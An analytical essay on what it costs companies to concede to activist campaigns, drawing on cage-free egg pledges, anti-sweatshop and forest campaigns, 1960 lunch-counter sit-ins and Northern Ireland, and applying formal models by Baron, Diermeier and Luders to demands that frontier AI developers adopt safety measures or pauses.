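# What it costs companies to concede: cage-free eggs, sweatshop reforms and frontier AI safety measures

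## What a concession costs and how to measure it

Activists who object to a company's conduct can ask a legislature, regulator or court to stop it, or they can pressure the company directly. Political scientists call the second approach *private politics*. Campaigners have used it against clothing brands over conditions in overseas factories, against supermarkets and restaurants over caged hens, and lately against the companies that build the most capable AI systems. Baron and Diermeier (2005), in *Strategic Activism and Nonmarket Strategy*, trace its growth to activists' belief that opponents can too easily block reform in public institutions. The company under pressure is the *target*, and the specific change campaigners ask for is the *demand*.

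A recent campaign over eggs shows the usual course of such campaigns. Ahold Delhaize, a Dutch-Belgian group, owns Food Lion, Stop & Shop, Hannaford and other American supermarket chains. In 2016, after talks with the Humane Society of the United States, it announced that its stores would sell only cage-free eggs, from hens that live outside wire battery cages, by 2025 or sooner (Humane World for Animals, *Parent company of Giant Food, Food Lion and Stop & Shop*; date from Bazzi, 2026, *Your Persistence Forced a Retail Giant to Step Up for Hens*). As the deadline approached, the company moved it to 2032 and gave no plan for meeting it. Animal welfare groups pressed for a plan for 15 months, according to The Humane League, which took part. Sustainable Food Business reports hundreds of protests and nearly a dozen undercover investigations. On 3 March 2026 the company published a schedule: 75%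 of its egg range cage-free in 2026, 85% by 2028, 90% by 2030 and all of it by 2032, with clearer signs on the shelves.

The campaigners called this a victory, and the company did give something up, but it had already set the 2032 date itself. In March 2026 it conceded intermediate steps, some signs and some of its freedom to fall behind schedule, so attributing the whole expense of cage-free eggs to those 15 months would overstate what the concession cost. The cost of a concession is the difference between what happens if the company agrees and what happens if it refuses, and only one of these outcomes can be observed.

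### What the target weighs

A campaign's target loses, or expects to lose, something either way: the *concession cost* if it meets the demand, and the *disruption cost* from the campaign if it refuses. The political scientist Joseph Luders developed both terms in a study of the American civil rights movement. Turner and De Fazio, in *Vacillators or Resisters?*, later applied his scheme to the Northern Ireland of 1968.

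A target has to compare the loss from conceding with the loss from refusing because a campaign won't let it carry on undisturbed. Baron and Diermeier treat a campaign as a take-it-or-leave-it offer with a demand, a reward for agreeing and a harm for refusing, and they liken it to extortion. The reward might be public praise, a seal of approval or a credible promise to leave the company alone afterwards. Roughly, a company that cares only about profit concedes when conceding looks like the smaller loss.

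A company decides whether to concede based on forecasts. The Rainforest Action Network, an environmental group, wanted the home improvement chain Lowe's to stop selling wood from old-growth forests, and Lowe's agreed before the group ran any advertisements. Open Philanthropy's *Why Are the US Corporate Cage-Free Campaigns Succeeding?*, written by the campaigns' main funder, describes many food companies that committed to cage-free eggs after seeing the plan for a campaign against them. In such cases, the disruption the company feared never happened, so its cost does not appear in the company's later accounts.

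When disruption occurs, lost sales are the easiest part to count. *Do Social Movements Improve Corporate Behaviors?* (Soule 2021) cites a 4.7% fall in sales after the anti-sweatshop campaigns of the 1990s, and $50 million in sales that Fruit of the Loom lost in a 2009 boycott over the closure of a factory in Honduras. Both figures come from slides arguing the "yes" side of the title's question, so they are not a random sample. Lost sales also exceed lost profits, because a company that sells fewer shirts buys less cloth. But sales figures leave out a great deal, including damage to a company's reputation. The Rainforest Action Network targets reputation, with up to 100 demonstrations in a day, and avoids the word "boycott" because it doubts it can prove to a target that sales have fallen.

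The cost of conceding differs between companies, even within a single cause. To end logging in old-growth forests, the same group first approached companies that merely bought the wood or paper and could concede fairly easily. Kinko's, a copy-shop chain, found the demand consistent with its existing environmental policy, and Home Depot and Lowe's had other products to sell. For the timber company Boise Cascade, the demand meant giving up part of its business. But the three customers' pledges to stop buying old-growth products raised the cost of refusing, since Boise Cascade was now about to lose some of that business anyway, and it agreed too.

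Luders sorts targets by whether their disruption costs and concession costs are high or low. A company or government accommodates the movement when disruption costs are high and concession costs are low, and resists when the reverse is true. If both are high it vacillates, mixing token concessions, negotiation and repression, and if both are low it follows local custom. Turner and De Fazio found that William Craig, Northern Ireland's minister of home affairs, did not fit this pattern. He faced high costs of both kinds and should have wavered, but he opposed the civil rights movement throughout, even after losing his cabinet post. They conclude that the calculation should include emotional and ideological costs. That seems right for company executives too, some of whom will refuse out of pride or agree out of conviction. But it weakens the theory, because an analyst who can add an unmeasured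 emotional cost after the event can explain any outcome. The test is therefore only worth running on costs that someone could have estimated beforehand.

### Cheap as a share of what?

When Aramark, a catering company, agreed to switch to cage-free eggs, it would not disclose the expense, but its representative called the premium "hefty". The Humane Society, which had negotiated with the company, cited a study that put the difference at about a penny an egg. Fortune (2015) reported both descriptions, and both can be true, because a caterer that uses 100 million eggs a year would pay an extra million dollars at a penny each.

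Suppose a chain of bakery cafés has revenue of $1 billion a year and profit of $40 million. Each year it sells 50 million butter pastries at $4 each and spends $20 million on butter. Campaigners ask it to buy butter only from farms that keep their cows on pasture. This butter costs 25% more, so agreeing would cost the chain $5 million a year.

| The $5 million set against | Size of the denominator | Share |
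|---|---|---|
| Spending on butter | $20 million | 25% |
| Spending on all ingredients | $250 million | 2% |
| Retail price of a butter pastry | $4 | 2.5% (10 cents) |
| Revenue | $1 billion | 0.5% |
| Profit | $40 million | 12.5% |

Every row is correct. A campaigner will probably mention the ten cents, and a finance director the eighth of profits. Which is closer to the truth depends on who pays. If the chain adds ten cents to each pastry and sells just as many, its customers pay the whole cost and its profit stays the same. If it keeps its prices the same, its owners lose an eighth of the profit. That share also depends on the chain's margin. If the chain had earned $200 million on the same revenue, meeting the demand would take 2.5% of its profit.

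The target can decide whether to concede without any of these percentages, by comparing $5 million a year with its estimate of what the campaign would cost. Comparing companies of different sizes, or eggs with AI, does require a percentage, and both sides must use the same denominator. An egg premium as a share of revenue cannot be compared with the cost of an AI safety measure as a share of computing costs.

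A measure's cost as a share of revenue is harder to pin down when a company is growing fast. Young companies often report a *run rate*, which is their current revenue scaled up to a full year. A company that took in $100 million last month has a run rate of $1.2 billion, even if it took in only $600 million over the past twelve months. A measure costing $12 million is then 1% of run rate or 2% of the past year's revenue. If the company is making a loss, the cost can't be expressed as a share of profit at all.

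### Four differences between costs

Some concessions cost money once and others cost money every year. The café chain will pay its $5 million every year for as long as it keeps its commitment. If it discounts future money at 10% a year, that is equivalent to paying $50 million today, which is more than a one-off kitchen refit at $30 million. Over the first four years, however, the refit costs $30 million and the annual payments total only $20 million, so executives who expect to leave within that time may see the refit as the more expensive option.

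A cost in time is also harder to measure than a cost in money. The café chain can look up the price of butter. But suppose a software company postpones a product by three months, and the product would have brought in $100 million a month. If customers wait, the company loses little, because it collects most of the money later. If they buy elsewhere for those three months and then return, it loses $300 million in revenue. If they sign with a rival and stay there, the loss continues after the delay, and its size depends on what the rival does next. Putting a price on time therefore requires a theory of competition, and most of the disagreement will be about that theory. Food companies have mostly been able to avoid this problem because a pledge can come with years of notice. Ahold Delhaize's first deadline was about nine years away, according to Bazzi's dating.

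The cost of a concession also depends on whether rivals make it too. The *unilateral cost* is the concession cost when one company concedes and its rivals do not, and the *industry-wide cost* is the concession cost to each company when all its rivals accept the same change. If the café chain alone buys the more expensive butter and raises its prices, some customers will switch to its rivals. If every bakery does the same, the chain loses only the customers who give up pastries. Baron and Diermeier report a case where a company acted on this difference. After Citigroup accepted the Rainforest Action Network's demands about financing environmentally damaging projects, its chief executive, Charles Prince, offered to telephone the group's next two targets, Bank of America and JP Morgan Chase, and urge them to do the same. The group accepted. A board member of the network told interviewers that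 companies could still thrive once their competitors faced the same requirements. Baron and Diermeier are less optimistic, because an industry with higher costs attracts less investment and supports fewer firms even when all its companies bear those costs. The industry-wide cost is therefore usually smaller than the unilateral cost, but it is not zero.

A *pledge* is a public promise to change, and *compliance* is carrying out the change. Animal Charity Evaluators' *Better for Animals* lists winning commitments and tracking their implementation as separate kinds of work, and the egg case shows why. In 2016 Ahold Delhaize made a cage-free pledge whose expense lay mostly in the future, then changed the deadline as it approached. A company that expects to be able to do this risks little by promising, perhaps only the embarrassment of being caught. Studies that count pledges as successes and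 then compare them with the full expense of compliance are matching promises made by some companies with expenses paid by others. Soule makes a related distinction between concrete and symbolic concessions.

### What an AI developer may have to accept

A *frontier AI developer*, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI, is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability available. Campaigners, governments or its own staff may ask it to adopt several kinds of safety measures. Some raise everyday operating costs, such as filters that screen what users ask and what a model answers, closer monitoring, or stronger security against theft. Others delay a release until the developer's staff or outside auditors have tested the model. A developer may also withhold a capability, either by releasing a model that refuses certain tasks it could perform or by offering those tasks only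 to approved customers. The most extreme measure is to stop training altogether.

The *safety tax* is the extra money, computing or time that a safety measure requires, or the performance that a developer loses by adopting it. A *pause condition* is a commitment to stop training or releasing a model if a stated danger appears or a stated safeguard is missing. Its cost may be close to zero for years and then become very large within a week.

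All four differences affect these measures, sometimes several at once. On 22 March 2026 nearly 200 people marched past the offices of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI to ask for a pause in building more advanced systems, on the condition that all major developers stop together (Coinlive, *San Francisco Streets Become A Stage For AI Opposition*, 2026). The demand is for a delay, and the protesters made it conditional so that no company would bear the cost of stopping alone. A single developer could pledge to join such a pause at very little cost, because it would have to stop only if its competitors agreed to.

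### The claim

The claim to test is that earlier campaigns won because conceding was cheap, and that conceding to serious AI safety demands would not be. Tyler Johnston, who had worked on corporate campaigns at The Humane League, made an early and clear version of this claim in a comment on *Corporate campaigns work* (Harris, 2023), which had proposed that AI safety groups copy the methods of animal advocates. In his experience, a food company's decision was close to a simple financial comparison, and switching to cage-free eggs had a low, bounded cost because it raised the price of one ingredient by a modest percentage. He saw no clear upper limit on the cost to an AI company that fears falling even slightly behind in a race. He described his view of what decides these campaigns as speculation from experience, not analysis.

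Conceding may have been cheap, but that may not be why the campaigns won. Open Philanthropy credits, among other things, a decade of relationships with food companies, an agreement among the main advocacy groups to concentrate on one issue, and pressure on each firm to follow its peers. To show that low cost explains the wins, one would need to compare successful campaigns with failed ones and find that the successful ones asked for cheaper concessions. If cheap demands failed as often as expensive ones, low cost would explain little.

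The claim that serious AI safety measures are costly is true by definition if a measure counts as serious only when it hurts the company. It is fairer to choose the measures first, by what they would do for safety, and then look up their costs. Johnston noticed a practical obstacle to this. Until somebody has specified what outside audits are, who conducts them and which models they cover, a company cannot really commit to them and nobody can estimate their cost. He added that companies tend to like vague commitments.

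Harris answered that the race could work in the campaigners' favour. If a small delay costs an AI developer a great deal, campaigners have considerable leverage when they threaten one. Johnston later wrote that he had become much less certain, since a competitive market that raises the cost of safeguards also raises the cost of bad publicity and other setbacks. If so, the cost of conceding and the cost of refusing both grow with the stakes of the race, and a high concession cost alone would not be enough to predict a refusal.

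## What formal models predict

Baron and Diermeier circulated a mathematical model of such campaigns as a working paper in 2005 and published it in 2007. It starts from the same comparison between the loss from conceding and the loss from refusing. In the basic version, companies that would find a change expensive refuse no more often than others, because activists ask them for less or leave them alone.

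### The campaign as an offer

The target has a current practice, x0, which might be the wage its overseas factories pay, and the activist demands a better one, xD. The symbol π stands for profit, so π(x0) is what the target earns if it carries on as before, and π(xD) is the smaller amount it earns after the change. If it agrees, it also receives the reward r. If it refuses, it suffers the harm h. It concedes only if

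π(xD) + r ≥ π(x0) − h

The left side is the target's payoff if it agrees, and the right side is its payoff if it refuses. The target concedes if the profit it gives up, π(x0) − π(xD), is no larger than the sum of the reward and the harm. That lost profit is the concession cost, and the harm, h, is the disruption cost.

Some companies do not make this calculation. Baron and Diermeier suppose that a target is responsive, and follows the inequality, with probability p. Otherwise it is recalcitrant and refuses any offer, perhaps on principle. The activist knows p but cannot tell which kind of company it faces. Its rewards and threats also use up its resources, and each extra unit of either takes more than the last. Its best plan is to choose a reward and a harm, then raise the demand until a responsive target would only just accept.

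The target also has to believe the threat. Harming a company that has already refused costs the activist money and wins nothing from that company. Baron and Diermeier therefore assume that activists follow through to protect their reputation with later targets. The Rainforest Action Network campaigned against two Mitsubishi companies for eight years, although it was clear early on that they were unlikely to change much.

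For a worked example, they let the target's profit fall by a fixed amount, η (the Greek letter eta), for each unit of change. Timber companies might differ in η, they suggest, because those in the north-western states already operate under strict rules and would have less far to go than those in the south. The activist values each unit of change at γ. It pays αr² to deliver a reward and βh² to inflict a harm, so a high α means that rewards are expensive to provide and a high β that harm is. The best demand then exceeds current practice by

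γ(pα + (1 − p)β) / (2η²αβ(1 − p))

Setting α, β and γ to 1 and p to 0.5 gives these results for one company where change is cheap and another where each unit costs twice as much:

| | η = 1 | η = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Demand, in units above current practice | 1 | 0.25 |
| Concession cost to the target | 1 | 0.5 |
| Reward for agreeing | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Harm for refusing | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Activist's expected gain | 0.25 | 0.0625 |
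| Chance that the target concedes | 50% | 50% |

When η doubles, a given reward and threat produce half as much change. Because pressure is now less effective, the activist also applies half as much of it, so the demand falls to a quarter of its previous level. The total concession cost falls even though each unit of change costs more.

The last row matters most for the claim that campaigns win when conceding is cheap. There, the chance of success is p, which does not depend on η. A researcher who compared many such campaigns would find no relationship between their success rates and the cost of change, even though every responsive company had weighed that cost carefully.

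A higher concession cost can even go with a higher success rate. Take a company with η = 1 that is responsive with probability 0.8. Because the activist will probably not have to carry out its threat, it makes a bigger one and demands 2.5 units. The concession cost is 2.5 and the success rate is 80%, compared with 1 and 50% for the first company in the table. Baron and Diermeier warn that studies of campaign success need to allow for this kind of selection.

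A high η also makes a company a less attractive target. The activist's expected gain falls to a quarter in the table, and activists cannot campaign against every company. The Rainforest Action Network, with an annual budget of $2 million to $2.5 million, expected each campaign to last three to five years and cost $1 million a year, and planned no more than three at a time. A group with such limits will tend to spend its money where change is cheaper.

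These results assume that the activist can shrink its demand. Suppose instead that it must ask for exactly one unit or nothing. With η = 2 and the other numbers unchanged, it would need a reward and a harm that add up to 2, and providing them would leave it with an expected loss of 0.5, so it would not campaign. With the other numbers held fixed, campaigns stop once η passes about 1.4. Few real demands are this rigid, since a food company can bargain over its deadline and an AI developer over the length of a pause. But where a demand is hard to divide, a high concession cost should keep some campaigns from starting, and a count of campaigns can easily miss these.

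### Companies that fight, or look as if they would

In the basic model, a responsive company gains nothing by resisting because the harm is certain to arrive, but real companies do resist. Weyerhaeuser, a timber company, defended its forestry in its employee newsletter. Boise Cascade wrote to the Rainforest Action Network's major donors and complained to the tax authorities about the group's charitable status, but this did not improve the company's position.

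Baron and Diermeier therefore add a version in which the target can fight with an intensity f. The campaign succeeds with probability

q = θh / (θh + f)

where θ measures the public's sympathy for the cause. More harm and more sympathy help the activist, and more fighting helps the company.

How hard the company fights depends on what it expects to happen if it loses. If a victorious activist raises its demand as far as it can, conceding after a defeat is exactly as bad for the company as suffering the harm. The company therefore fights to avoid the harm, and the cost of the original demand doesn't affect how hard it fights. If each unit of fighting costs the company k, and the fight takes up a fraction δ of the campaign's planned length, the campaign's chance of success is √(θk/(1 − δ)), which again does not include η. With θ = 1 and both k and δ at 0.2, that chance is 50%. Doubling the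 harm makes the company fight twice as hard, but the chance stays at 50%.

The result changes if the activist can commit to its original demand. The chance of success is then multiplied by √(h/N), where h is the harm and N is the concession cost minus the reward. With the same numbers, a company that fights loses half the time if N equals the harm, and 71% of the time if N is half the harm. A costlier concession therefore makes a win less likely, but an activist who understands this will lower the demand until a responsive company prefers to concede at once. Only recalcitrant companies then fight, and they refuse to change even when they lose. So in this version, too, an expensive change mostly leads to a smaller demand, provided the activist has judged the company's costs correctly.

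A company can also discourage campaigns by seeming unlikely to give in. In the model, activists demand more of companies with a high p and threaten them with more harm, so a company that would concede has a reason to hide it. Baron and Diermeier mention suing the environmental regulator and fighting shareholder resolutions as ways to build a reputation for toughness. By the same logic, it can make sense to refuse a cheap demand, because the full cost of conceding includes whatever activists ask for next.

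It is less clear that activists treat soft companies more harshly. Baron and Diermeier cite a study of Starbucks by Paul Argenti, who concluded that truly responsible companies are more likely to be attacked. The online experiment in *Extending Nonmarket Strategy* (2016) suggests the opposite. Participants played activists and internet companies, and those playing a confrontational activist planned a milder campaign against a company with a basic privacy policy than against one with none. The experimenters wanted to measure such tendencies and did not present the result as a test of the theory. People playing a game may also be kinder than campaigners who need a victory to show their donors.

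### When the activist misjudges the cost

Activists usually have to guess what conceding would cost a company. *Strategic Activism in an Uncertain World* (van der Made, 2019) models this uncertainty. In the model, the company knows its own costs but not how much the activist cares about the issue. A committed activist can prove its commitment by conspicuously spending money beforehand, for instance on an expensive investigation. Sometimes the company still refuses, and the result is what van der Made calls an impasse, a large campaign that costs both sides a good deal.

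A numerical example shows how an impasse arises. Suppose that a product is worth 1 to customers who are sure it was made harmlessly, but that customers initially see a 20% chance that it was not. Production costs nothing, so the company charges 0.8, sells to everyone and earns 0.8 per customer. A committed activist then threatens to tell 40% of customers that the product was made harmfully. In van der Made's formulas, that campaign would cut profit to about 0.54 per customer. If the company adopts a clean method instead, it can charge 1, but each unit costs c to make. It therefore switches only if c is below about 0.46.

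If the activist knows only that the company's cost of conceding, c, is equally likely to be anywhere between 0.2 and 1, the chance of an impasse is 68%. An activist who cared twice as much would inform 80% of customers, and the chance would fall to 36%. Impasses also become rarer if low values of c are more likely. In this model, then, the cost of conceding predicts failure, because companies facing the same threat refuse only if their costs are above a threshold.

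In Van der Made's model, activists still prefer companies that can probably change cheaply. He expects them to start with these companies and move on to harder cases in the same industry later, so the changes they win become more costly over time. If he is right, a movement's early victories are a poor guide to how it will do with expensive demands. For this reason alone, the record of the first cage-free pledges might make the campaigners' method look more effective than it is.

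The company in Van der Made's model is a monopolist. He guesses that with several companies, only some would adopt the cleaner method, because the difference between their products could then benefit both the companies that switched and those that did not. Competition would then make conceding cheaper for some companies, whereas the usual worry is that it makes conceding more expensive.

### Rivals

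Baron and Diermeier's account includes that usual worry by counting any ground a company loses to its rivals as part of the concession cost. η is therefore larger for a company that has to change alone, especially if its rivals compete more aggressively once they see it weakened. Suppose η is 2 for a bank that changes alone and 1 if its rivals change too. By the figures in the table above, an activist would demand only a quarter as much from the bank if it had to change alone as if its rivals changed too.

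This gives activists a reason to persuade the first target that its rivals are next. If the target believes them, it can expect its disadvantage to be temporary. It might even end up with better terms than its rivals, because a first victory attracts donations that pay for a harder campaign against the second company, and the Rainforest Action Network asks each company in an industry to do more than the one before. The first company still has to survive until its rivals concede, and whether an AI developer can do so depends on how quickly developers overtake one another.

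Citigroup's behaviour fits this reasoning. It resisted the network's demands on project finance for three years and then conceded. In the model, a company at the point of conceding earns less than an identical rival that no activist has approached, and the difference equals the harm h. Such a company wants its rivals to make the same change, which would explain why Citigroup's chief executive offered to telephone the next two banks. Bank of America conceded immediately and JP Morgan Chase after a year.

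Bank of America may have agreed quickly because Citigroup's move had made conceding cheaper, or because Citigroup's defeat had shown what refusing would bring. Alan Murray of the *Wall Street Journal* instead argued that three years of scandal had left the big banks without the courage or credibility to stand up to the activists. In the model, that corresponds to a high p, which is separate from the cost of the change. Baron and Diermeier do not estimate the cost to any of the three banks, so the case illustrates their argument but does not test it.

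Companies can also agree to concede together. During the campaign, Citigroup and three other banks drew up the Equator Principles, a common set of standards for the projects they finance. *Extending Nonmarket Strategy* reports that 80 banks in 34 countries were applying them a decade later. Under a common standard, a company faces the cost of conceding along with the rest of its industry instead of the cost of conceding alone, which should make the standard easier to accept. The companies that write the standard can also keep its requirements modest.

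Most of this reasoning about rivals is given in words rather than equations. The equations for the basic campaign have a single target, whose η is fixed in advance. Baron and Diermeier acknowledge that their model cannot show whether activists should press the companies in an industry one at a time or all at once.

### Changing before anyone asks

A company can improve its practices before a campaign begins. In the worked example with η = 1, an improvement of 0.25 units gives the activist as much as it could expect from campaigning, so an activist who keeps its word will stay away. The company loses 0.25 by improving early, but would lose 0.5 if it waited for the campaign and then refused. Conceding at that point would also leave it 0.5 worse off, because it would lose 1 and receive a reward of 0.5. If the activist cannot be trusted, improving early is pointless, because the activist will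 accept the 0.25 units and then demand a full unit more.

Suppose an activist can afford only one campaign and must choose between two identical companies. Each company has a reason to improve slightly more than the other so that the activist targets its rival. Baron and Diermeier's working paper concludes that this race takes both companies beyond what a campaign would have demanded. Their formulas do not support this in the worked example, where the campaign would demand one unit of change but each company stops at half a unit, because improving further would cost it more than the campaign would. The race still increases the total change, since the two companies together change by one unit before any campaign, whereas a campaign against one of them, with an even chance of success, would produce half a unit on average.

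*Self-Regulation and the Market for Activism* (Baron, 2016) extends the idea to a range of companies, from soft ones that are vulnerable to a campaign to hard ones that are not. Companies have to decide how far to improve before they know whether an activist will target them, and activists cannot promise to leave them alone. A company is safe only if it has improved so much that a campaign is no longer worth the activist's effort.

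Deterring a campaign is expensive for a soft company, because activists would gain so much from targeting it. Some soft companies therefore risk a campaign and improve only enough to make it less likely to succeed. Deterrence is less expensive for harder companies, and the hardest ignore activists and maximise their profits, although activists may still reach them through their suppliers and customers. A stronger threat leads to fewer campaigns, because more companies change in advance.

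If companies behave roughly this way, recorded campaigns over-represent companies that were easy to harm and had chosen not to protect themselves beforehand. The campaigns' success rate is therefore weak evidence about companies that are hard to pressure. It also leaves out changes made by companies that activists never approached, some of which may have been expensive.

### Luders's four responses

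Luders starts from the same two costs and makes a different prediction. Turner and De Fazio reproduce his scheme as a table, which in simplified form looks like this:

| | Low concession cost | High concession cost |
|---|---|---|
| **Low disruption cost** | Conform: follow local custom | Resist: oppose the movement firmly |
| **High disruption cost** | Accommodate: concede | Vacillate: switch between token concessions, negotiation and repression |

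Luders estimates the costs separately for each demand, since a movement may make both cheap and expensive demands of the same target. In either row of his table, a higher concession cost makes a clean victory less likely. In Baron and Diermeier's basic model, the concession cost does not affect the chance of victory.

The two accounts disagree because Luders treats the demand as fixed. A movement that wants the vote for everyone, for example, will ask the same of a sympathetic town and a hostile one. Baron and Diermeier's activist instead adjusts each demand to its target until the concession cost minus the reward equals the harm. Because these two amounts would be equal in every such campaign, a researcher could not use them to tell which companies would concede. Luders's table should therefore work best for demands that a movement cannot trim and become least reliable where professional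 campaigners have tailored the demand to the company.

The two models also differ on what happens when the stakes rise on both sides. In Baron and Diermeier's inequality, only the difference between the two losses matters, so a target choosing between losses of 10 and 9 decides the same way as one choosing between losses of 2 and 1. Luders expects the first target to waver and the second to follow local custom. If the losses from conceding and refusing both grow as the AI race intensifies, as Johnston came to think they might, Luders's table would place AI developers among the vacillators, who sometimes offer token concessions and negotiate, and at other times push back. Baron and Diermeier's basic model can't represent wavering because the target responds only once, although Citigroup resisted for three years and then made a deal, which looks a little like wavering.

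Both accounts depend on telling the two costs apart, which can be difficult. Baron and Diermeier cite Monroe Friedman's research on People for the Ethical Treatment of Animals, whose campaigns to stop animal testing succeeded against cosmetics companies and failed against pharmaceutical ones. They suggest that the public can more easily take part in a campaign against a cosmetics company, which raises the company's disruption cost. But giving up animal tests would presumably also cost a drug company more. Either difference would move drug companies towards the "resist" cell, so this contrast cannot show which one mattered.

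### Targets that act on principle

In *The Calculus of Compromise*, Luders (2010) tries to explain targets' decisions by their costs, without appealing to ideology or emotion. He argues that most white southerners preferred segregation but had little to lose, economically or politically, by giving it up. But some targets, like William Craig in Northern Ireland, apparently refuse to concede out of conviction.

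Baron and Diermeier allow for such people through p. The activist has to estimate p before the campaign, from the company's reputation and past conduct, so principle is part of the prediction and not an extra cost that an analyst adds after the prediction fails. But p stays the same however much the activist asks for, so a recalcitrant company in the model refuses a trivial request as firmly as a ruinous one. That seems unrealistic, because an executive who dislikes giving in to pressure may still agree to something trivial to be rid of the problem, and hold out only when the demand would seriously hurt the company. If so, p falls as the concession cost rises, and cost affects the chance of success after all.

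A company's principles can also help campaigners. The Rainforest Action Network chose Ford as the American car maker to press on climate change, although General Motors had shown more opposition to climate measures. Ford's chairman, Bill Ford, had supported environmental causes, and the company had promised to improve the fuel economy of its sport utility vehicles by 25% by 2005, then announced that it would miss the goal. The network thought Ford was more likely to agree, and also easier to harm because it sold most of its vehicles under one prominent brand. By the same reasoning, campaigners are likely to ask more of an AI developer that talks a great deal about safety than of one that does not. If that developer concedes more often, its sympathy for their aims may explain this better than the cost of its concessions.

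## What studies of past campaigns found

Luders expects costly demands to fail more often than cheap ones, whereas in Baron and Diermeier's basic model the cost of a change has no effect on the chance of winning it. Several research teams have collected the outcomes of hundreds of campaigns, but hardly any could find out what a concession would have cost, which makes it hard to tell which view is right. At best they had a substitute that was easier to observe, such as the strength of local segregationists or the distance from a planned shop to the nearest existing one.

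### Segregated lunch counters

In 1960 many department stores in the American South sold goods to black customers but would not let them sit down at the lunch counter. Serving them there required no new equipment, so the cost of conceding depended on how white customers reacted. Stores that refused lost sales during protests.

Luders (2010), in *Local Struggles*, used case studies of local campaigns against businesses and politicians who faced different costs, to check whether those costs predicted how each target responded. His account, as summarised by Biggs and Andrews in *Protest Campaigns and Movement Success* (2015), distinguishes businesses by how easily a protest could hurt them. Downtown shops, businesses with many black customers and branches of national chains were vulnerable, while farms and factories were less so. Conceding cost a shop more where militant segregationists were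 active, because white customers might boycott it.

Case studies like these can show how a shopkeeper weighed one loss against another, but not how often demands for costlier concessions failed. Researchers who estimate the costs from records of a decision also usually know its outcome already, which may bias their estimates.

Biggs and Andrews used statistics instead. They collected data on 334 Southern towns and cities with at least 10,000 people, of whom at least 1,000 were not white. Students held sit-ins at segregated businesses in 66 of these places between 1 February and 14 April 1960. By the end of 1961, 90 of the 334 had at least one desegregated lunch counter. The analysis estimates p, the probability that a city desegregated, from this equation:

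ln(p / (1 − p)) = α + ΣβₖXₖ + δ₁S + δ₂T

Each X is a characteristic of the city, such as the average income of its black residents. S is 1 if the city had a sit-in and 0 if not, and T adds up the sit-ins in other cities, giving more weight to nearer ones. The fraction p / (1 − p) is the odds of success. If the odds become five times as high, a city's chance of desegregating rises from 10% to 36%.

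| Difference between cities | Odds of desegregation by the end of 1960 | Same comparison by the end of 1961, and in a second list of cities |
|---|---|---|
| The city had a sit-in | 5 times higher | 4.8 and 6.9 times higher |
| Black residents earned $2,100 on average, not $1,500 | More than doubled | At least as large |
| Strict segregationists won 98% of the county's vote, not 58% | Cut by three-quarters | Weaker, and not statistically significant |
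| The county had a white racial organisation | Cut by five-sixths | Cut by about three-quarters, then by about half (not significant) |

Sit-ins and black customers' spending power raised the cost of refusing. Biggs and Andrews class the segregationist vote and white racial organisations as political conditions, but both can also serve as rough measures of the cost of conceding, since they suggest how many white people would punish a shop for giving in. Concessions were less likely where these measures were higher. The effect of a white racial organisation slightly more than cancelled out that of a sit-in, so the odds of a concession were about 15% lower in a city with both than in a city with neither. These estimates are imprecise, however. Given the standard error, a sit-in could have multiplied the odds by anything from about 1.5 to 16.

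The evidence on disruption is also firmer than the evidence on concession cost. The effect of sit-ins remained when Biggs and Andrews compared only cities in the same state and when they used the second list, but the effects of the two measures of white opposition weakened. Those measures also reflect more than the losses a shop expected from conceding. Segregationist votes would be high where shopkeepers were segregationists or where officials obstructed a settlement. In Albany, Georgia, the city commission blocked businesses that were trying to concede.

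Businesses' reluctance to desegregate alone is the clearest sign that cost mattered. The managers of the Woolworths and Kress stores in Austin refused to desegregate unless locally owned shops joined them, because they did not want to be singled out as Yankees. Six stores in Nashville desegregated their lunch counters on the same day, on a trial basis and without advance publicity. Between August and September 1960, a city close to others that had already desegregated was about four times as likely to follow as one a moderate distance away. This fits the idea that conceding costs less once others have done it, although some businesses may have moved early to avoid a protest of their own. The effect of being close to desegregated cities had disappeared by the summer of 1961.

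Lunch counters also desegregated before other businesses did. In May 1963 the Department of Justice counted 204 cities with a desegregated lunch counter, 163 with a desegregated hotel or motel, 141 with a desegregated restaurant and 109 with a desegregated theatre. Biggs and Andrews attribute this to the department stores that ran the lunch counters, which depended on black shoppers and so were vulnerable to a boycott. But conceding may also have cost the stores less than it cost restaurants, because meals were a sideline for a department store and a restaurant's whole business.

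### One cabinet and several demands

Northern Ireland in 1968 allows a cleaner comparison, because the unionist government faced several demands in the same few weeks. The civil rights movement wanted fair allocation of public housing and a vote for every adult in local elections, where the right to vote depended on paying property rates. Turner and De Fazio used cabinet minutes, letters and interviews to estimate what the government would lose by granting each demand.

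Concessions on housing or the structure of local government would lose the cabinet some loyalist voters. Votes for all would anger those voters more, and would also let more Catholics vote, who mostly opposed the government. The reform plan that Prime Minister Terence O'Neill announced on 22 November 1968 followed this order, promising fairer housing, an ombudsman to hear complaints and an end to the extra votes held by companies, but not votes for all.

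The cabinet refused universal suffrage even though the pressure was strongest on that demand, so differences in pressure do not explain the omission. Britain's prime minister, Harold Wilson, threatened to end all financial agreements with Northern Ireland if it did not settle the voting question, and later wrote that his government would impose universal suffrage. The cabinet's own chief whip warned that a package without the vote would not end the protests. For this one target, the cost of conceding seems to explain which demands it granted in November, but not the final outcome, because the governing party accepted universal suffrage the following April.

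William Craig, the minister of home affairs, behaved differently from his colleagues. Local police officers had advised that a march planned for 16 November could go ahead along its full route. Craig replied with letters from loyalists who threatened retaliation, and banned marches for a month. When British ministers pressed him on widening the vote in local elections, he proposed moving important powers from local councils to the Northern Ireland government. A wider vote would then have mattered less, because the councils would have been left with jobs like street lighting and refuse collection.

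Turner and De Fazio explain Craig's resistance mainly by ideology and emotion, but they also consider his ambitions. After losing office he led a hard-line loyalist movement, helped by his record of refusal. If he already expected this in 1968, he had less to lose by refusing than his colleagues did, and Luders's table would correctly classify him as a resister. Turner and De Fazio doubt that this reconciles the case with Luders's theory, because Craig was already resisting while he still had a ministry to lose. The case does show that what an organisation stands to lose can differ from what the decision-maker does.

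### Wal-Mart's proposed stores

Residents who oppose a new supermarket usually want to stop it from opening at all. That demand is hard to scale back, so it is close to the fixed demands for which Luders's reasoning should work best. The concession cost is the profit the company gives up by building elsewhere or not at all.

*Trouble in Store* (Ingram, Yue and Rao, 2010) covers 1,599 stores that Wal-Mart proposed in the United States between 1998 and 2005. Protests arose against 563 of them. Wal-Mart opened 35% of the opposed stores and roughly 81% of the others, as calculated from the study's totals. Protests probably account for much of the difference, but Wal-Mart also dropped some stores that nobody had protested against.

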